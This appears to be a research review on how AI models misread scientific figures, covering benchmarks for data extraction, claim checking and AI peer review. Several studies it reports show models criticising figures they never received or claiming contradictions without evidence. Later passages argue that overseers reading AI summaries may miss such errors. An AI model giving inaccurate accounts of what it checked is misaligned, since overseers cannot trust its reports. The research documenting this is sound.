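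Chen and colleagues' results give this reasoning some support. When participants had a single description, they most often noticed missing detail. One participant knew that an image was a graph and asked why the description left out its horizontal axis. A description that reverses an arrow gives readers no such clue, because nothing is missing from the sentence.

People notice an omission only if they expect the missing item, as they do with the axes of a graph. They often have no reason to expect a particular arrow, so they may not notice when it is missing. An omission can also do as much harm as a false statement, for example if a description of a medicine bottle leaves out the warning label.

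Kim and colleagues found that a description can be accurate and still leave out details that readers need. Ten blind or low-vision people listened to descriptions of 3D models, asked questions about them and rebuilt the shapes in clay. Sighted researchers played the AI assistant and answered from prepared scripts, so the study tested what good descriptions could achieve without a real AI system's mistakes. The descriptions gave participants an adequate general impression, but were consistently inadequate when participants had to specify a change to a 3D model, because this depended on features they hadn't known to ask about. An engineer who wants to modify a circuit from a description of its diagram might have the same difficulty, though the study did not include diagrams.

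None of these studies measures how much a reversed arrow harms a blind reader compared with a missing detail. Benchmarks do penalise these errors differently, but the penalties come from formulas or the researchers' own judgement. For example, if a description omits one of a diagram's five arrows but is otherwise correct, Edge F1 falls from 1 to 0.89. Reversing that arrow instead lowers it to 0.8, almost twice the drop. The difference in scores does not measure how many readers each error would mislead.

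Much of the research on AI image descriptions was not designed to show how errors affect blind and low-vision readers. Cardia and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of AI descriptions for science and engineering images and found that the studies relied heavily on word-overlap scores, which are poor measures of whether people find a description useful or trust it.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could prepare three descriptions of the same diagram: one correct, one with an arrow reversed and one with that arrow left out. Different groups of blind readers would each get one version, answer questions that depend on the arrow, and rate how sure they were, with the option to answer that the description doesn't give the answer. The most important result would be the number of confident wrong answers in each group, because those are the errors a reader has no reason to check.

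## Can literature reviews rely on figures read by machine?

A literature review gathers what many papers have found on one question, and a meta-analysis pools their numbers into a single estimate. Software now does some of the reading for both, and it has to read figures because some results appear nowhere else. *Automated Large-Scale Extraction of Nanotoxicity Data from the Literature* describes software that originally searched only short passages of text. It could find the names of materials but did poorly at finding doses, exposure times and test results, which toxicology papers often report in figures and tables. The researchers rebuilt it to read the images too.

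### From the PDF to stored text

On its way into a review, a figure usually passes through six steps, and errors can enter at every one.

1. Software extracts the text and images from the PDF. If it extracts only images, it misses any figure that the PDF stores as lines and shapes.
2. It crops the figure out of the page. PlotPick, a free tool that Carstensen (2026) presents in *PlotPick*, searches for text such as "Figure 1" and crops the area around the figure above it. A bad crop can cut off an axis or a legend.
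3. It matches the figure to a caption. A wrong match can mislead the model, since weaker models tend to repeat a caption's false claims.
4. A vision-language model describes the figure or converts it to a table. It may misread a value, swap two labels or leave out a series.
5. The system stores the result, sometimes without its warnings. PlotPick highlights uncertain values on screen but omits these flags from its Excel and CSV files.
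6. A search later retrieves the stored text, and a language model uses it to write part of the review. The search can find a false description as easily as a true one, but it can't find a result that the description left out.

If only the text extracted from a figure is kept, a later check can still catch an impossible value or a conflict with another passage in the paper. But it can't detect that a model read a bar of 20 as 14, because the record would be the same if the bar were really 14. A second model can't find the mistake either, unless it also receives the image.

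Some designs make errors easier to trace. *SALSA* (2026), an assistant for summarising literature, can read a plot in two ways. The first recognises the text and detects the plotted lines separately, and the user can correct the axis limits or series labels. The second sends the figure to a vision-language model, which provides no intermediate results to correct, so a user who spots a wrong value can't tell whether the model misread the axis, the legend or the line.

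### How accurate are the numbers?

The best evidence on real figures comes from biology preprints whose authors also released the data behind their plots. In *PlotGround*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 1,119 questions they had written about such figures. Each question asked for one value, such as the height of a particular bar. The table shows how often six of the models came within 5% and within 2% of the true value.

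| Model | Within 5% | Within 2% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 77.9% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.1% | 60.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 47.0% | 29.3% |

Some of the errors were large. One bar, with a value of 4.99, extended visibly past 4, the last number on the axis. Eight of the 16 models answered exactly 4, an error of 20%. Models also had trouble with logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal ratios. One model answered 300 for a point at 252.59, although the two positions are close together on the plot.

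A meta-analysis of five trials that takes two bars from each needs ten values. If errors were independent, GPT-5.6 Sol would read all ten to within 5% only about 26% of the time, and all ten to within 2% about 5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues chose large, uncrowded bars and points where they could, so models may do worse on the values that a review needs.

People can do much better than this when they work carefully. Before testing the models, reviewers read each value with WebPlotDigitizer, a program in which a person marks the axes and data points. Going by the counts Zhang and colleagues report, the reviewers' readings were within 2% of the answer for about 96% of the final questions. The comparison favours people, because the researchers dropped questions when the reviewers couldn't read the figure reliably.

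Ordinary human extraction is less accurate. In an earlier study that Carstensen cites, two people agreed with the original trial data 75% and 73% of the time when they used digitising software, and 66% and 69% of the time when they estimated values by eye. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* cites earlier work in which data extraction contributed to errors in up to 67% of meta-analyses. A model therefore doesn't have to be perfect to match current practice, but nobody has shown that it makes the same kinds of mistakes as people.

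*A computer vision-based approach for automatically extracting data from bar chart raster images* (Cardaras, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared software with human extraction for a medical review. The program uses text recognition and geometric rules instead of a vision-language model. The researchers ran it on 28 bar charts from ten trials of treatments for macular degeneration, an eye disease. As the standard, they used the average of two people's measurements of the same bars.

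The program recognised 26 of the charts and found 292 of their 369 bars. Of the bars it found, 81.2% were within 5% of the human value and 48.6% were within 1%. If missed bars count as failures, 64% of all bars were within 5%. The program read 0.18 units too low on average, but 95% of the differences fell between about 2.9 too low and 2.6 too high. A small average error can therefore hide larger errors in individual trials. Most of the worst cases came from misread digits, especially confusion of 2 and 7, or from bars with unclear edges.

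*Leveraging Vision Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs for Automated Data Extraction from Plots* (2025) reports an average error of about 5% or less on published plots. Its method has a language model extract the data, write code to redraw the plot and compare the two images. Carstensen tested nine models on 300 computer-generated charts, and they scored between 79.1% and 96.0%. But the scoring ignores which series a number belongs to, so a table with two series swapped can still get a perfect score. Carstensen also didn't test the PlotPick tool as a whole, and warns users to check every value against the figure.

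Survival curves need a different kind of extraction. A Kaplan–Meier curve shows the estimated share of patients still alive over time and drops when patients die. Researchers can reconstruct approximate records for individual patients from the curve and a table of how many patients remain. *KM-GPT* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) automated this process and applied it to a meta-analysis of immunotherapy for stomach cancer.

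The image's resolution limits how precisely anyone can read a survival curve. *StochIKM* (2026), which uses GPT-5 to read the curves, puts the limit at about one pixel for the time of a drop and half the line's thickness for its height. On a plot that covers 60 months in 600 pixels and is 400 pixels high, with a line 4 pixels thick, even a perfect reading could be off by about three days and half a percentage point. *RESOLVE-IPD* (2025) avoids this limit by reading the curve's coordinates directly from the PDF, which works only if the file stores the curve as lines instead of pixels. Forest plots, which show each study's result with its margin of error, often print the numbers as text. PlotGround has no questions about forest plots and only three about survival curves.

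Software should use the data behind a figure when they are available. Zhang and colleagues gave 500 questions to an agent running Claude Sonnet 5, which could open a paper's files, enlarge figures and measure pixels. It answered 90.0% of the questions correctly to within 5% when it had the figures, and 97.4% when it had the source tables instead. Using the tables also cut the cost by 72%. But only 28% of the preprints with supplementary files included a table in a format such as Excel or CSV.

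### One figure in a pooled average

This example uses five invented trials of a painkiller. Each paper has a bar chart of the average fall in pain on a 100-point scale, with one bar for the drug and one for a placebo. The table shows the true values, then the differences a review would contain after either of two mistakes with trial A.

| Trial | Drug | Placebo | True difference | Trial A's 20 read as 14 | Trial A's labels swapped |
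|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 | +8 | +2 | −8 |
| B | 16 | 14 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| C | 13 | 15 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| D | 16 | 14 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| E | 14 | 15 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Average** | **15.8** | **14.0** | **+1.8** | **+0.6** | **−1.4** |

If the trials have equal weight, the drug beats the placebo by 1.8 points. Misreading one bar reduces the advantage to 0.6. Swapping the labels reverses the finding, making the drug seem less effective than the placebo. A check for implausible values would miss the swap, because all ten numbers are still correct readings of real bars and lie between 12 and 20.

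How much an error changes the pooled result depends on the trial's weight. If a trial has weight w and a true difference d, misreading one of its bars by e changes the pooled difference by w × e, while a swap changes it by 2 × w × d. In this example, the changes are 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 and 2 × 0.2 × 8 = 3.2. A swap reverses a positive result whenever the trial contributes more than half of it, as trial A does with 1.6 of the 1.8 points. Real meta-analyses usually give more weight to more precise trials, so an error in a large trial tends to change the result more.

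If all five trials had found a difference of 8, the swap would lower the average to 4.8 without changing its sign. Trial A would also stand out, which might prompt someone to recheck the figure. The same mistake is harder to notice when the trials already disagree.

Small errors can matter too. Meta-analyses often divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. Carstensen gives the example of group averages of 20 and 22 with a standard deviation of 5, which makes the effect (22 − 20) ÷ 5 = 0.40. If each average is misread by up to 5%, the calculated effect could be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.82. All of these readings would count as correct in a test that allows a 5% error.

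No study appears to have measured how errors in reading figures change the conclusions of a finished review. Cardaras and colleagues came close when they used their program's output in a small sample meta-analysis and plotted the manual and automatic values side by side, but they did not compare pooled estimates. Someone could test this by repeating completed reviews with a model's readings in place of the human ones, but for now the painkiller example shows only what can happen.

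*MacAma*, a system of AI agents for meta-analysis, searches for papers and extracts text automatically but leaves human researchers to read values from plots, because those values directly determine the result. *What level of automation is “good enough”?* tests language models on data extraction more generally and concludes that they aren't reliable enough for full automation.

### Checking a statement against the figure

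If a system keeps the image, a model could check each stored statement against it before the statement enters a review. Several benchmarks test this ability by asking models whether a given figure supports a given claim.

For *MUSCICLAIMS*, Lal, Bandham and colleagues (2025) took 505 supported claims from papers in physics, chemistry and biology. People then altered each claim by hand so that the figure contradicted it. They made four kinds of change:

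- reversing a direction, such as "high concentration" to "low concentration"
- reversing a comparison, so that "X is stronger than Y" became "Y is stronger than X"
- changing a number
- breaking the link between an observation and the conclusion drawn from it.

The researchers also paired each original claim with an unrelated figure from the same paper, for a total of 1,515 items. Models had to choose between "support", "contradict" and "neutral". The best of the 12 models, o3 and o4-mini, had an average F1 of 0.72, and most scored between 0.3 and 0.5 when they answered without reasoning first.

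Models strongly tended to label claims as supported. Without reasoning first, GPT-4o recognised 93% of the supported claims but only 23% of the contradicted ones. For o4-mini the figures were 84% and 57%. A reviewer who relied on either model to check extracted statements would accept most of the true ones but also many of the false ones.

GPT-4o also made little use of the figures. On the biology claims, it scored 0.52 with the figure and caption and 0.50 with the caption alone. Some models did better when given only the relevant panel of a figure, but they were poor at finding that panel themselves. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact scores are out of date.

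*M2-Verify*, by Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), is much larger, with 469,264 claims from 16 fields in medicine and other sciences. Language models wrote the claims and altered some to make them false. Experts who checked samples agreed with 84.9% of the medical labels and 79.2% of the other labels, so a model that judged every claim correctly might still score below 100%. The best of the 12 models tested had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims) of 73.0% on medical claims and 68.1% on other claims.

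The researchers broke down the medical results by type of change for six open models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of them.

| Change to the claim | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mistral Small 3.1 | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal and abnormal swapped | 85.8 | 84.9 | 60.0 |
| Degree of certainty changed | 83.3 | 83.3 | 50.0 |
| Number changed | 79.0 | 78.4 | 37.7 |
| Diagnosis replaced | 74.8 | 65.0 | 37.4 |
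| Description reversed, e.g. "significant" to "minimal" | 74.8 | 70.5 | 35.3 |
| Location moved to a nearby body part | 61.6 | 63.0 | 20.5 |
| Comparison reversed, "A > B" to "B > A" | 48.2 | 50.0 | 21.4 |

The paper's summary emphasises the fall from 85.8% to 61.6%, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B did even worse on reversed comparisons. The swapped labels in the painkiller example would produce this kind of false claim. Some scores are based on few cases. All six models' certainty scores are multiples of one sixth, which suggests a very small sample. Ansari and colleagues don't give a breakdown for the commercial models.

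*SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell if a figure or table supports a claim. The researchers took claims from 180 papers and altered the figures and tables so that they no longer supported the claims. In figures, they most often swapped names in the legend. They left the claims unchanged because altering them can give the answer away, for example if false claims contain "not" more often. Most claims come with two versions of the evidence, one that supports the claim and one that doesn't. A model gets credit only if it judges both correctly, which would happen 25% of the time by guessing.

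*SciLens* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) checks a claim against a figure or table by splitting the claim into parts and linking each part to a specific element. It accepts the claim only if the evidence supports every central part. With Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open model, it reached a macro-F1 of 79.2% but got only 63.1% of the pairs right.

The gap between accuracy on single items and accuracy on pairs shows how often a model gives the same verdict after the evidence changes. A model that calls every claim supported would judge half the balanced items correctly but get no pairs right. If SciLens's 79.2% is treated as its share of correct answers, then it gave the same verdict for both versions in roughly 32 of every 100 pairs, even though only one version supported the claim, and got both wrong in about five more.

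Figures were harder than tables. On figures alone, SciLens had a macro-F1 of 74.3% and got 54.3% of the pairs right, compared with 38.8% for the same model with a plain prompt. It improved the results for swapped legends from 39.7% to 54.0%, but for swapped category labels only from 39.1% to 43.5%. In a small test of 35 figure items, people averaged a macro-F1 of 89.6%.

Newer models do better, but a competition on the same data produced some misleadingly high scores. Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task*, report that the two best systems got 98.1% of the pairs right by comparing the two versions of the evidence. A literature review can't do this because it has only the published version. The best system that judged each version separately got 73.8%. In one team's tests without the comparison, Claude Fable 5 got 74.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol got 70.2% on tables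 and figures combined.

The VerifyAI team converted the images to text and had a separate model judge the claims from that text. It got 72.2% of the pairs right, close to the best independent system, so stored text can sometimes preserve enough to check a claim. However, more than half of the test items were tables, which are easier to convert to text than figures. Ho and colleagues also say that people could spot most of the altered evidence relatively easily, and that nobody knows how common such mismatches are in real papers.

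## Can AI reviewers catch a figure that contradicts its paper?

A peer reviewer has to decide what to check in a whole manuscript, whereas a benchmark that tests whether a figure supports a claim supplies both. AI models now do a good deal of peer review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AAAI conference, a large meeting of AI researchers, gave each of 22,977 papers one labelled AI review alongside the human ones, for less than a dollar per paper. Other AI reviews carry no label. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that about 21% of the official reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) were entirely AI-generated, according to *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026). Conference rules on this differ. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*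 (2026) notes that ICLR 2026 let reviewers write with language models, while NeurIPS 2025, another large AI conference, prohibited them for core reviewing tasks.

AI systems also write papers and draw the figures in them, so someone who oversees research may depend on one model to draw a figure, another to describe it and a third to compare it with the text. If the third model misses a contradiction, there may be nobody else checking for it.

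### Contradictions that human reviewers found

*PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from mistakes that reviewers caught in real papers. The researchers started with 18,009 public reviews of papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 and 2025. They used only rejected or withdrawn papers whose authors had not replied to the reviews, because authors who reply usually fix the mistakes. A language model picked out 6,056 possible inconsistencies, and human annotators checked the reviewers' comments against the papers, which left 384 inconsistencies in 353 papers. About 24% were within a single figure and 22% were between a figure and the text. Selch and colleagues report that reviewers flagged at least one such mistake in 17% of the papers submitted in 2025.

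The benchmark has three multiple-choice tasks, each with four options. A model must identify the inconsistency, choose how to fix it, or find which other element of the paper conflicts with a given one. The 21 models tested had average scores from 27.8% to 53.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-5 with high reasoning scored highest.

Models did worse when given more of the paper. GPT-5 identified 63.8% of the inconsistencies when given only the conflicting parts, 58.1% when given the full page and 46.9% when given the whole paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 65.9% to 39.8%. Small print may explain part of the drop, since the researchers fitted each whole paper into five images.

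The wording of the options can also give away the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right inconsistency 57.6% of the time without seeing any of the paper. Selch and colleagues therefore rewrote the options in a uniform, structured format, which cut that score to 34.0%. They used this format for the main results.

They also tested eight experienced computer scientists, who answered 77.5% of the questions correctly from excerpts and 65.0% from whole papers. These scores aren't directly comparable with the models' scores, because the people saw the answer options in ordinary language. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.8% on whole papers with ordinary-language options and 37.8% with structured ones. Each person also answered only ten questions.

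PRISMM-Bench makes the task easier in one important way. The question tells the model that an inconsistency exists, which a reviewer doesn't know.

### A photograph in the text input

*When Figures Disagree with Text*, by Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), a different team from PlotGround's, removed that help. One of its examples is a 16-page manuscript with a diagram of a processing pipeline. According to the caption, the pipeline has three setups, for multimodal, visual and textual inputs. In the diagram, however, a photograph goes into the text setup.

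No sentence in the manuscript points out the conflict, so a reviewer has to pick this diagram out of all the figures and tables and notice that the photograph contradicts the word "textual" in the caption. A model could easily write a fluent paragraph about the three setups without doing this, and if it took the input types from the caption, its paragraph would hide the mistake.

The researchers took 31 complete manuscripts from PRISMM-Bench, each with a documented contradiction involving a figure. They gave six models images of every page and asked for a thorough, critical review. They also told the models in the prompt not to assume that the paper contained an error. Each model reviewed each paper up to eight times, four with the original pages and four with a border drawn around either the flawed figure or another one. This produced 1,445 reviews.

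Two judge models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.4, then compared each review with the documented contradiction. A review counted as a diagnosis only if both accepted it. The outcomes were:

- 39.4% of the reviews did not mention the flawed figure
- 34.2% mentioned it without raising a concern
- 23.2% raised a concern, but the judges did not accept it as the documented contradiction
- 3.3%, or 47 reviews, diagnosed the contradiction.

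Of the reviews, 60.6% mentioned the flawed figure, but this doesn't mean the models suspected a problem. In the 25 papers that allowed a comparison, reviews mentioned the flawed figure 57.9% of the time and the nearest sound figure or table 53.6% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The border around the flawed figure made no clear difference to diagnosis.

Most of the unaccepted concerns weren't about contradictions. GPT-6 Astra read 276 of these reviews without knowing the right answer and found that only 30% claimed that two parts of the paper conflicted. A review that discusses or even criticises a figure is therefore weak evidence that the model compared the figure with the text.

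### Telling the model where to look

In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues changed the request to see what would help. One change was to name the flawed figure without saying that anything was wrong with it, and another was to ask the model to check for contradictions. Each version of the request produced 186 reviews, one by each model for each paper. The table shows the percentage of reviews that the judges accepted as diagnoses.

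| | Figure not named | Figure named |
|---|---|---|
| No request to check for contradictions | 4.3 | 20.4 |
| Request to check for contradictions | 7.0 | 17.2 |

Naming the figure made reviews almost five times as likely to catch the contradiction, though about four in five still missed it. Asking for a check had no clear effect, but the results don't rule out a gain of up to nine percentage points when the figure wasn't named.

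The request made the models claim more contradictions. When the prompt named the figure, 44% of reviews claimed that two elements of the paper conflicted. Adding the request raised this to 54%, but no more reviews identified the right conflict. Some of the extra claims may be false alarms, and others may be real problems that nobody had documented.

Naming a figure may also partly hint that something is wrong with it. Zhang and colleagues did not test what happens when the named figure is sound, so their study doesn't show how often the models would have invented a problem. That error rate matters to anyone who wants to apply the result by asking about every figure in turn.

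The benefit varied greatly between models. The first two columns of percentages below come from the 1,445 open-ended reviews. The last two come from the separate run, where each percentage is based on only 31 reviews.

| Model | Mentioned the figure | Diagnosed the contradiction | Separate run: diagnosed, figure not named | Separate run: diagnosed, figure named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.8 | 15.3 | 16.1 | 45.2 |
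| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4 | 2.9 | 9.7 | 35.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 16.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 73.3 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 54.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 37 of the 47 open-ended diagnoses. It sometimes caught contradictions, while the other five models included in the 3.3% average almost never did. GPT-5.4 mentioned the flawed figure far more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro but diagnosed fewer contradictions.

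Finding the right figure is only part of the difficulty. For 14 papers, the researchers gave the models a crop of the flawed element next to the sentence it contradicted, and the judges accepted only 15.5% of the reviews. When the prompt only named the figure in the same papers, they accepted 22.6%. Both rates are low, and with so few papers, the difference between them means little.

The models also did poorly when they chose which figures to check. Zhang and colleagues asked each model to list the five figures or tables most central to the paper's claims, then check the top three for contradictions. The models diagnosed the contradiction in only 4.8% of attempts. The top three included the flawed figure 34% of the time, so a figure's importance to the paper is a poor guide to whether it contains a mistake. Even when the flawed figure was in the top three, the models diagnosed the contradiction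 in only 4 of 64 attempts. Ranking figures by how likely they are to be wrong might work better, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Reviews based on text alone

Some reviewing software extracts the text of a paper and ignores the images. In 20 of the 31 papers, the evidence of the contradiction was only in the drawing, for example in the route of an arrow or the height of a bar. Models that received only the text diagnosed none of these contradictions in 120 reviews. They diagnosed 2 when they received page images, and 19 when the figure was also named.

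The zero was expected, since the evidence was missing. More worryingly, the models often carried on as if nothing were missing, as other models did when OpenAI removed the charts from CharXiv. Across all 31 papers, 36% of the text-only reviews claimed to have found a contradiction, compared with 23% of the ordinary reviews with images. Other studies found models criticising figures they had never received. In *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), for example, a model that had only the text complained that Figure 8 "lacks clear axis labels and scaling information".

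Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found that half of the text-only reviews by two open models described figures the models had not been given. Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The models found 12.1% of them with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% with a prompt to compare the abstract with the tables, and the figures with their descriptions. Supplying the figures lowered detection and raised the scores the models gave the papers.

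Alharbi's result seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that asking for a check had only a weak effect. One likely reason is that most of the errors in Alharbi's study could be found by comparing one passage or table with another. Only nine appeared solely in a figure, and neither model reliably checked any of the visual errors against the image. Asking for a check may help a model compare pieces of text but not compare text with a drawing. This explanation is untested, since the two studies used different models and prompts.

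### How far to trust the 3.3%

The judges in Zhang and colleagues' study were too generous. Two of the researchers read 100 of the open-ended reviews without knowing which model had written them or what the judges had decided. The judges had accepted 20 diagnoses in this sample, and of the 19 that could be settled, both researchers confirmed only 10. The two researchers never both confirmed a review that the judges had rejected, so neither the judges nor the researchers had missed many correct diagnoses. If the same share held for all 47 accepted diagnoses, about 25 would be right, or 1.7% of the reviews, but the sample is too small to rely on this figure.

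Nobody checked the separate run this way, so the true rate with the figure named may also be well below 20.4%. The improvement from naming the figure is more reliable than either percentage if the judges were about equally lenient in both cases.

The true rate could also be higher, because the judges couldn't settle 175 of the reviews and the researchers counted all of these as failures. If all 175 were correct diagnoses, the rate would be 15.4%. That is very unlikely, because a second pair of judge models settled most of these reviews and rejected nearly all of the ones they settled.

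Some of the documented contradictions are debatable. One paper supplied 10 of the 47 diagnoses. Its table shows how often a search procedure selected each set of input features, and its figure shows how well systems performed after training. The two rankings differ, but they measure different things, so both could be right. Without this paper, the rate falls to 2.6%. In 18 of the 31 papers, the figure conflicts with a reviewer's expectation rather than with a specific statement elsewhere in the manuscript, and a model could reasonably disagree with the reviewer.

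According to the study's supplement, the models diagnosed nothing in 15 of the papers, and none of those papers had the conflicting claim in a caption. But the accompanying table lists 17 such papers, and in two of them the claim is in a caption.

The results also cover a narrow set of papers and models. All the papers were submitted to one AI conference and then rejected or withdrawn, and they are somewhat longer than the other candidates in PRISMM-Bench. The three OpenAI models ran with low reasoning effort. The researchers used three stronger models, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, as judges but not as reviewers. Given the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the rest, the best current models might do much better than 3.3%.

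### The missing human baseline

Selch and colleagues built their collection from contradictions that reviewers had reported, so the study doesn't show that people are better than models at catching them. A human reviewer caught every contradiction in the collection, but it leaves out all those that every reviewer missed. Even for the ones it includes, one reviewer may have noticed the problem while two or three others read the same figure and saw nothing wrong.

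A fair comparison with human reviewers would give new reviewers the same 31 manuscripts and the same neutral request, with no hint, and grade their reviews in the same way. Zhang and colleagues didn't do this. The eight people in Selch and colleagues' study knew there was an inconsistency and chose from four descriptions of it, so their 65.0% score is almost no evidence of what they would have found unaided.

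Research on ordinary reviews suggests that human reviewers might catch only a small share of figures that contradict their papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. A second human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the points the first had raised, and an AI reviewer raised 27.1%. If figure contradictions are like other criticisms, most reviewers would miss a contradiction that a colleague had found. Contradictions might be different, though, because many other criticisms are matters of judgement rather than fact.

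The AI reviewers' criticisms were good overall. The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's points correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. However, AI reviewers repeated one another far more than people did. Similar points made up 21% of comparisons between two AI reviewers and 3% of those between two people. Adding AI reviewers may therefore bring in fewer new observations than adding people.

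### Errors in text are easier to find

AI reviewers catch many errors in a paper's text. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in the text of ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each found 60. But in Zhang and colleagues' open-ended reviews, Claude Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed 15.3% of the figure contradictions and GPT-5.4 diagnosed 0.8%.

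Several other studies report rates similar to Litvak's:

- The AAAI review system found 63.9% of 783 errors that Biswas and colleagues had planted in the source files of published papers. A single prompt to a model found 42.9%.
- An AI checker described in *To Err Is Human* (2025) found 61.9% of the mistakes planted in tables and figures. People confirmed 83.2% of the problems it reported in a sample of published papers.
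- Gemini 3.1 Pro found over half of 29 real errors in equations and proofs, according to *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026). The errors came from a collection of 91 real mistakes in 83 papers that *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced.

These rates don't prove that figures caused the low scores in Zhang and colleagues' study. Most of the errors were planted, which may have made them easier to find, as it did for judge models checking captions. The checker in *To Err Is Human* was also looking specifically for mistakes, and its 61.9% covers both figures and tables, which can be read as text.

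The equation errors are a stronger comparison because they were real. Even so, to measure how much harder figures are, a researcher would need to test the same models, with the same prompt, on real errors in both text and figures. Until then, users of AI reviewers shouldn't assume that success with equations and statistics extends to diagrams.

### When models draw the figures

A model that draws a figure for a paper can introduce a contradiction that no person has seen. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of automated research, warns that AI-generated figures may look professional but contain wrong labels or numerical relationships. The obvious safeguard is to have another model check the figure.

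*PaperBanana* (Zhu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) builds this safeguard into a system that draws method diagrams for papers. Language models plan the diagram from the paper's text, and an image generator draws it. A critic model then compares the drawing with the text and generates corrections, over three rounds. A judge model compared 292 generated diagrams with the ones people had drawn for the same papers. Each generated diagram scored 100 for a win, 50 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

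The system's diagrams averaged 45.8 for faithfulness, slightly below the 50 that would mean parity with people. They scored higher overall, at 60.2, because the judge found them more concise and attractive. Without the critic, faithfulness was only 30.7. But Zhu and colleagues report that the most common remaining errors were arrows with the wrong direction or endpoints, and that critic models often missed them.

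The 45.8 may be too high, because Gemini-3-Pro was both the judge and the default model for the rest of the system, including the critic. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many wrong arrows the judge missed.

Zhu and colleagues compared the judge with two people on 50 diagrams. For faithfulness, Kendall's tau, which measures how often two rankings put pairs of items in the same order, was 0.43. Without ties, that would mean the judge and the people put about seven pairs in ten in the same order, where chance would give five. Zhu and colleagues call such correlations strong, but a judge with this level of agreement will often be wrong about an individual diagram.

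More detailed scoring may work better. *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026) lists the relations that a figure must show and has at least two judge models check each one, including its direction. *SciFig* (2026) combines several kinds of automatic checks and reports a correlation of up to 0.92 with the ratings of 60 experts. This correlation is a different statistic from Kendall's tau, and the ratings cover several aspects of quality, so it doesn't measure how often the checks catch a wrong arrow. Both methods still rely on models to read the drawings. In tests on published computer science figures, *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026) found that verifying captions was still the main weakness of automatic scoring.

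### Reading a summary instead of the figure

None of these studies measured what happens when a person oversees research by reading AI summaries of it, so the rest of this argument is inference from their results.

Suppose an overseer reads a model's summary of the manuscript with the misdirected photograph. If the model relies on the caption, it will report that the third setup takes text, and the overseer cannot tell that the drawing contradicts the caption. The same happens if the model describes the drawing accurately but leaves out the photograph. The overseer can catch the contradiction only if the summary mentions the photograph and where it goes, and must still compare that description with the caption. A short summary will usually omit such a detail because nobody knew in advance that it mattered.

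The overseer also loses the chance to notice something by accident. A person who opens a paper to look at one result may see that a curve in the next panel ends too early, or that two supposedly different plots are identical. A summary contains only what the model selected. The blind readers discussed earlier face the same limitation, but a sighted overseer can open the figure at any time.

If an AI review attached to the summary discusses Figure 3 at length and reports no problem, a reader may assume that the model compared the figure with the text. Zhang and colleagues' results show that this assumption is usually unsafe for the models they tested.

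People don't have time to examine every figure either. AAAI received more than 30,000 initial submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. In Biswas and colleagues' survey, 46.6% of responding reviewers and senior committee members agreed that the AI review had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. An overseer who reads AI reviews of a hundred papers may well catch more mistakes overall than one who reads five papers closely, but the mistakes left over would include many that are visible only in the figures.

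When AI systems carry out research, the data and records behind a figure could provide an independent check, but they are often unavailable. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research, a few of them older than language models. They found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Code alone may not regenerate the exact plot in a paper, especially if the system ran many experiments and reported one. An overseer would then have little besides the figure to compare with the system's account of its results.

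## What makes descriptions more accurate?

Researchers have tried to reduce misreadings of figures at every stage, from the input image to the finished text. Several of these fixes work, but mostly for older or smaller models, and each can introduce new errors.

### Finding the arrows first

An object detector can look for arrows before the vision-language model answers anything. The pipeline in *Arrow-Guided VLM*, from 2025, works roughly in this order:

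1. Text-recognition software reads the words and records their positions.
2. A detector, trained on labelled flowcharts, finds the boxes, the arrows and the two ends of each arrow.
3. The program assigns text to a box if the two overlap by more than half.
4. It matches each arrow to its two ends, then links each end to the box beside it.
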